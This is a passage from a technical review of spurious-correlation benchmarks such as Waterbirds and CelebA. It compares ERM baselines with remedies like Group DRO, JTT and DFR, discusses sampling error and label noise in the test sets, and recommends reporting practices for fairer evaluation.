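| Images | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Background generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
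| Conflicting background colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting background texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Background removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 15 to 19 points and OpenCLIP's by 6 to 7. The paper's text gives OpenCLIP's drop as about 2 points, which doesn't match its table. These are drops in average accuracy for each condition, so they aren't comparable with worst-group scores on Waterbirds.

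Fathi and colleagues attribute the reliance on backgrounds to how the classifier adds up its error over the whole image. A large background contributes more to the total than a small object does, even when the object distinguishes the classes. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, showed the same general pattern.

The two diffusion studies used different baselines. Li, Kumar and Pathak's diffusion classifier far outperformed a ResNet trained from scratch, which is a weak baseline on a dataset as small as Waterbirds. The diffusion classifier's worst-group accuracy is only a few points above that of a pretrained ResNet-50 under ERM, and well below what the same ResNet-50 reaches after last-layer retraining.

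## How much of the reported improvement survives a fair comparison?

A remedy's reported gain depends on the ERM baseline it is compared with. On Waterbirds, published worst-group accuracies for ERM range from 60.0% to more than 80%, even though the models are nominally the same pretrained ResNet-50. Against a well-tuned baseline, most of the gain from Just Train Twice (JTT) and Group DRO disappears, while deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps more than half of its gain.

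### Why ERM baselines differ

Two benchmark studies re-ran ERM alongside many remedies. *Change is Hard* covers 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models on image datasets. Their ERM scores on Waterbirds fall in the middle and upper part of the published range:

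| Source | ERM, worst group | Training and choice of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | 300 passes, unaltered images |
| Sagawa and colleagues, tuned | 63.7% | Chosen by worst-group validation accuracy |
| *Change is Hard* | 69.1% | 16 random settings, chosen by worst-class validation accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | 72.6% | Chosen by worst-group validation accuracy |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 100 passes, random crops and mirroring |
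| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 16 random settings, chosen by worst-group validation accuracy |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues | 80.8% | Corrected version of the dataset |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 50 random settings, chosen by worst-group validation accuracy |

Training length and weight penalty can account for differences of this size. Kirichenko and colleagues tested eight combinations of settings and got scores from 24.1% to 76.5%, a wider range than that of all the scores in the table.

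Altering the training images seems to matter less. Heavy augmentation barely changed ERM's score in the background-swapping study. In *Change is Hard*, Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, scored 77.5% against ERM's 69.1%, but ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 4.7 points. Class balancing also had small effects on Waterbirds. In *Change is Hard*, drawing equally from both classes added 0.9 points and reweighting them added 2.8. Idrissi and colleagues balanced the classes by discarding landbirds, which lowered the score by 3.1 points.

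The rule for choosing a model has a larger effect. *Change is Hard* compared several rules for when to stop training, on six datasets that did not include Waterbirds. Stopping at the highest average validation accuracy left worst-group test accuracy 15.0 points below the best available stopping point. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, left it 1.8 points below. On CelebA the gaps were 18.6 and 5.0 points.

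Worst-class accuracy would be a poor guide if the validation set had the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, because a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of each class right. On the actual validation set, which is balanced, the same classifier would get only about 50% of each class right.

The number of settings tried probably matters too, since Idrissi and colleagues searched much more widely than Sagawa and colleagues and got an ERM score 22 points higher. These studies changed several things at once, so we can't tell exactly how much each change contributed to the spread.

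### How the gains shrink

The table below gives each method's gain in worst-group accuracy over ERM, in percentage points. The original figures are from the papers that introduced the methods, and the Group DRO figures are measured against the tuned ERM baseline. Joshi and colleagues tuned every method, including ERM, with a group-labelled validation set. *Change is Hard* provides the figures obtained without group labels, where Group DRO and DFR balanced classes instead of groups.

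| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, re-run with labels | Waterbirds, re-run without labels | CelebA, original | CelebA, re-run with labels | CelebA, re-run without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 14.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 2.8 | −9.3 |
| Group DRO | 27.7 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| DFR | 18.0 | 10.5 | 19.9 | 41.4 | 10.4 | 16.1 |

Group DRO's gain over ERM on Waterbirds was 22.1 points smaller in the re-run with labels than in the original paper. The better ERM baseline accounts for 16.4 of those points. The other 5.7 come from Group DRO's lower score, which was 91.4% in the original paper and 85.7% in the re-run.

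Tuning ERM by worst-group accuracy had little effect on its average accuracy on Waterbirds, which was still 97.8%. On CelebA, the tuned ERM network reached 78.7% on the worst group but only 83.4% on average, compared with the 95.3% average that Kirichenko and colleagues report for ERM. DFR was better on both measures in the re-run, with 89.1% on the worst group and 91.3% on average. The smaller gain in worst-group accuracy therefore does not capture all of DFR's advantage on CelebA.

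Whether ERM should have access to a group-labelled validation set depends on the purpose of the comparison. DFR beats ERM tuned with the same group labels, which is the relevant comparison for an engineer who has them. This result fits Kirichenko and colleagues' recommendation to use the labels to improve the model instead of only to tune it. For an engineer without any group labels, the relevant comparison is the re-run without labels, where JTT's gain on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between ERM runs.

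### The main methods side by side

The published column below follows the table of Kirichenko and colleagues, who ran ERM and DFR themselves. Their figures for JTT, Correct-n-Contrast, subsampling and Group DRO match those in the original papers exactly, so they evidently copied them, and they probably copied the figures for Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) too. Joshi and colleagues re-ran every method in the last column, where ± gives the standard deviation over three runs. Each cell lists worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, on Waterbirds.

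| Method | Group labels, training set | Group labels, validation set | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None in published figure; tuning in re-run | 74.9%, 98.1% (own run) | 80.1 ± 0.7%, 97.8% |
| JTT | None | Tuning | 86.7%, 93.3% (copied) | 83.1 ± 3.5%, 90.6% |
| EIIL | None | Tuning | – | 83.5 ± 2.8%, 94.2% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | None | Tuning | 88.5%, 90.9% (copied) | – |
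| SPARE | None | Tuning | – | 91.6 ± 0.8%, 96.2% |
| SSA | None | Training and tuning | 89.0%, 92.2% (probably copied) | 85.1 ± 1.3%, 96.7% |
| DFR | None | Training and tuning | 92.9%, 94.2% (own run) | 90.6 ± 0.4%, 93.4% |
| Subsampling | All images | Tuning | 89.1%, no average (copied) | – |
| Group-balanced sampling | All images | Tuning | – | 88.1 ± 0.6%, 95.5% |
| Group DRO | All images | Tuning | 91.4%, 93.5% (copied) | 85.7 ± 0.8%, 94.3% |
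| PDE | All images | Tuning | – | 90.3 ± 0.3%, 92.4% |

SPARE infers groups by clustering a network's outputs early in training, then samples the clusters evenly. PDE begins with a small balanced set and gradually adds the remaining images.

The re-run is not fully independent. Two of its five authors, Yu Yang and Baharan Mirzasoleiman, also helped to create SPARE, which had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and PDE, which had the highest on CelebA. Researchers often know better how to tune their own methods, so this overlap may have favoured SPARE and PDE, though it doesn't show that the comparison was biased. The concern applies less to the results for JTT, DFR and Group DRO.

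### What differences can 642 test images support?

Waterbirds on land, usually the worst group, has 642 test images. If a classifier's true accuracy on such images is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{642}}.$$

The standard error of a single classifier's accuracy is 1.2 points at 90% accuracy, 1.6 at 80% and 1.9 at 60%. For two classifiers near 90% with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, so a difference must exceed about 3.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

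By this standard, DFR's published lead of 1.5 points over Group DRO is not significant, but its leads over Correct-n-Contrast (4.4) and JTT (6.2) are. Among the re-run methods, SPARE, DFR and PDE do not differ significantly from one another, and all three beat Group DRO by more than sampling error would explain. JTT's 3.0-point lead over ERM is not significant, since the threshold for accuracies near 80% is about 4.2 points even before allowing for variation between JTT's training runs.

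Repeating the training doesn't remove the sampling error, because every run is tested on the same 642 images. The published DFR score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs, which is about one image. A fresh set of 642 images would typically change the score by about 1 point.

Comparisons can be more precise when both classifiers are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones. If exactly one classifier is correct on a share $d$ of the 642 images, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/642}$. With $d = 8\%$, it falls from 1.7 points to 1.1. Calculating $d$ requires each classifier's prediction for each image, which a table of group accuracies doesn't contain.

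Taking the lowest group score also biases worst-group accuracy slightly downward. If both waterbird groups had a true accuracy of 90%, the lower of their two measured scores would average about 89.3%.

Methods are even harder to tell apart on CelebA, because only 180 of its test images show blond men. Two methods with worst-group accuracy near 88% have to differ by almost 7 points to be distinguishable. In the re-run, group-balanced sampling, DFR, SSA, Group DRO and PDE all scored between 88.6% and 91.0%, so their order means very little.

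### Do the gains extend to other datasets?

*Change is Hard* grouped its datasets by the main way training and test data differ. Where this was a spurious correlation, balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while balancing the data used to train the feature extractor lowered it by 0.3 points. This result independently supports last-layer retraining.

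The Waterbirds validation set probably explains much of DFR's 89.0% in that study, a remarkably high score for a method with no group labels. Classifier retraining (CRT), which refits the last layer on class-balanced training images, scored only 76.3%. If DFR used the validation images, as it normally does, balancing the classes would also have balanced the backgrounds. On CelebA, where balancing the classes would not balance the groups, DFR led CRT by 4.1 points, compared with 12.7 on Waterbirds.

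None of the methods did much better than ERM on a version of ImageNet-9, which the study uses as a test of unfamiliar backgrounds. ERM scored 76.8%, DFR 74.4% and the best method, CRT, 78.2%. A method that corrects for a known imbalance can do little when the training data don't contain the relevant backgrounds.

Results on natural photographs were more encouraging when the training set included some animals on unusual backgrounds. Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals from ImageNet photographs of landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. In each class, photographs with the usual background outnumber the others by 20 to 1. With a CLIP-pretrained ResNet-50, ERM reached 39.0% accuracy on the worst group and 75.8% on average. DFR reached 66.5% and 80.0%, and group-balanced sampling 69.9% and 79.1%. The worst-group gains are far larger than on Waterbirds and don't depend on pasting birds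 onto backgrounds, but both methods still misclassified roughly a third of the worst group's images.

Tuning also raised worst-group results on UrbanCars, which has two misleading cues. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random settings per method and improved on the worst-group results reported by Li, Evtimov and colleagues by 23% on average. Poor tuning therefore explained some of the difficulty of handling two cues at once. On every dataset, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings gave.

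### Two validation images per minority group

Most tests of DFR and Group DRO have used hundreds of minority images. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested them with far fewer. None of their five datasets is Waterbirds:

- Squares contains artificial images in which the brightness of a small square defines the class and the brightness of the background is the spurious feature.
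- CelebA Smiling has a watermark whose opacity usually matches the expression.
- CelebA Blond uses gender as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue images with or without cancer, and the colour depends on the hospital.
- Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with size as the spurious feature.

For the first four, they made small sets of 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of images, which leaves eight training and two validation images in each minority group. In the asymmetric version, only one group is this small. Follicles keeps its natural proportions.

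They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch by ERM on each set, then applied each remedy to that same network. P-ClArC removes the estimated direction of the spurious feature from the network's internal representation, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to that direction. CFKD edits images to change the network's prediction, has a teacher label the edited images, and adds to the training set those for which the prediction should not have changed.

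They inferred group labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Where a cell has two figures, the first is with true group labels and the second with inferred ones. CFKD uses no group labels, true or inferred.

| Dataset | ERM | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 50.3%, 49.0% | 4.8%, 5.0% | 53.6%, 75.2% | 37.3%, 39.7% |
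| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 58.8%, 56.0% | 50.0%, 45.2% | 81.0%, 73.8% | 63.0%, 32.2% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 4.8%, 40.8% | 34.1%, 18.8% | 32.6%, 12.6% | 27.6%, 34.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 65.4% | 14.3% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 39.4% | 35.8% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 66.1% | 55.8% |
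| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 23.0% | 68.7% | 62.6% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 75.6%, 38.6% | 60.5%, 57.5% | 54.9%, 34.7% | 65.3%, 32.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7%, 59.3% | 70.8%, 66.7% | 66.7%, 45.8% | 66.7%, 66.7% |

With true labels, worst-group accuracy averaged 35.8% for DFR, 48.4% for Group DRO and 63.4% for CFKD, compared with 22.3% for ERM. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine sets. On those five, switching from true to inferred labels lowered DFR's average from 44.0% to 38.6% and Group DRO's from 51.2% to 48.7%.

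DFR was at a disadvantage here because Delzer and Bender refitted its last layer on images that the network had already trained on. They usually used only 32 images, and the network classified most of those sets perfectly from the start. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images for this reason. CFKD had help from a teacher network trained on balanced data, which the other methods lacked. Bender also appears to be the lead author of the work that introduced CFKD. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method is best, but the study shows that DFR can fail when minority images are this scarce.

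Delzer and Bender warn that two validation images per minority group make the choice of settings unreliable. The measured accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one network is right on 80% of such images and another on 50%, the worse network will match or beat the better one on two random images 44% of the time. The study chose most models by the average of the four group accuracies, and each of these images moves that average by 12.5 points.

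Some results in the table seem to come from this noise. On the symmetric Smiling set, Group DRO scored 4.8% with true labels and 40.8% with labels inferred by SpRAy, although only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. Worse labels are unlikely to have caused a 36-point improvement.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Alavi's class shares imply that roughly 7% to 9% of the images labelled as waterbirds in Waterbirds show landbirds, such as meadowlarks. If the errors are spread evenly, they affect about 40 to 60 of the 642 test images labelled as waterbirds on land. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would then score about 91% to 93% on that group, close to DFR's published 92.9%.

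This is not a ceiling, however, since ConvNeXt Large reached 97.2% after last-layer retraining. The label errors follow species, so a network can learn from the training set that meadowlarks are waterbirds and be marked correct for the same mistake on the test set. Differences of a few points near 90% may therefore partly measure how well a method learns the wrong labels.

Group DRO still beat ERM on Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues' corrected dataset, which gives some reassurance about the broader result. Rescoring existing networks with corrected test labels would show how much the label errors affect the ranking of the other methods, without new training.

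### What a sound evaluation should report

For a fair comparison, researchers should tune ERM over as many settings as the proposed remedy, using the same validation labels, and report how many settings they tried. They should also compare the methods without using group labels for tuning, and again with a validation set that has the same group proportions as the training set. Such a validation set may contain very few minority images, so they should report the number of images in each group.

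Papers should report the accuracy and number of test images for all four groups, the weights used to compute the average, and the variation over several training runs. Publishing the individual predictions would allow paired comparisons and rescoring with corrected labels. Papers should also mark any result copied from another paper and state which version of the dataset it was measured on. Waterbirds images are composites, so researchers could easily enlarge the critical test group by pasting all 1,284 test waterbirds onto land. At 90% accuracy, this would reduce the standard error from 1.2 to 0.8 percentage points.

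Group accuracies also don't measure precision, which is how often a predicted label is right. *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. With the training proportions of Waterbirds, the group error rates of Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network imply that about 95% of the birds it labels "waterbird" have that label in the dataset. For a classifier that is right on 93% of every group, the figure is 80%, because landbirds are much more common. Someone using a classifier to find waterbirds might reasonably prefer the ERM network, despite its 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land.
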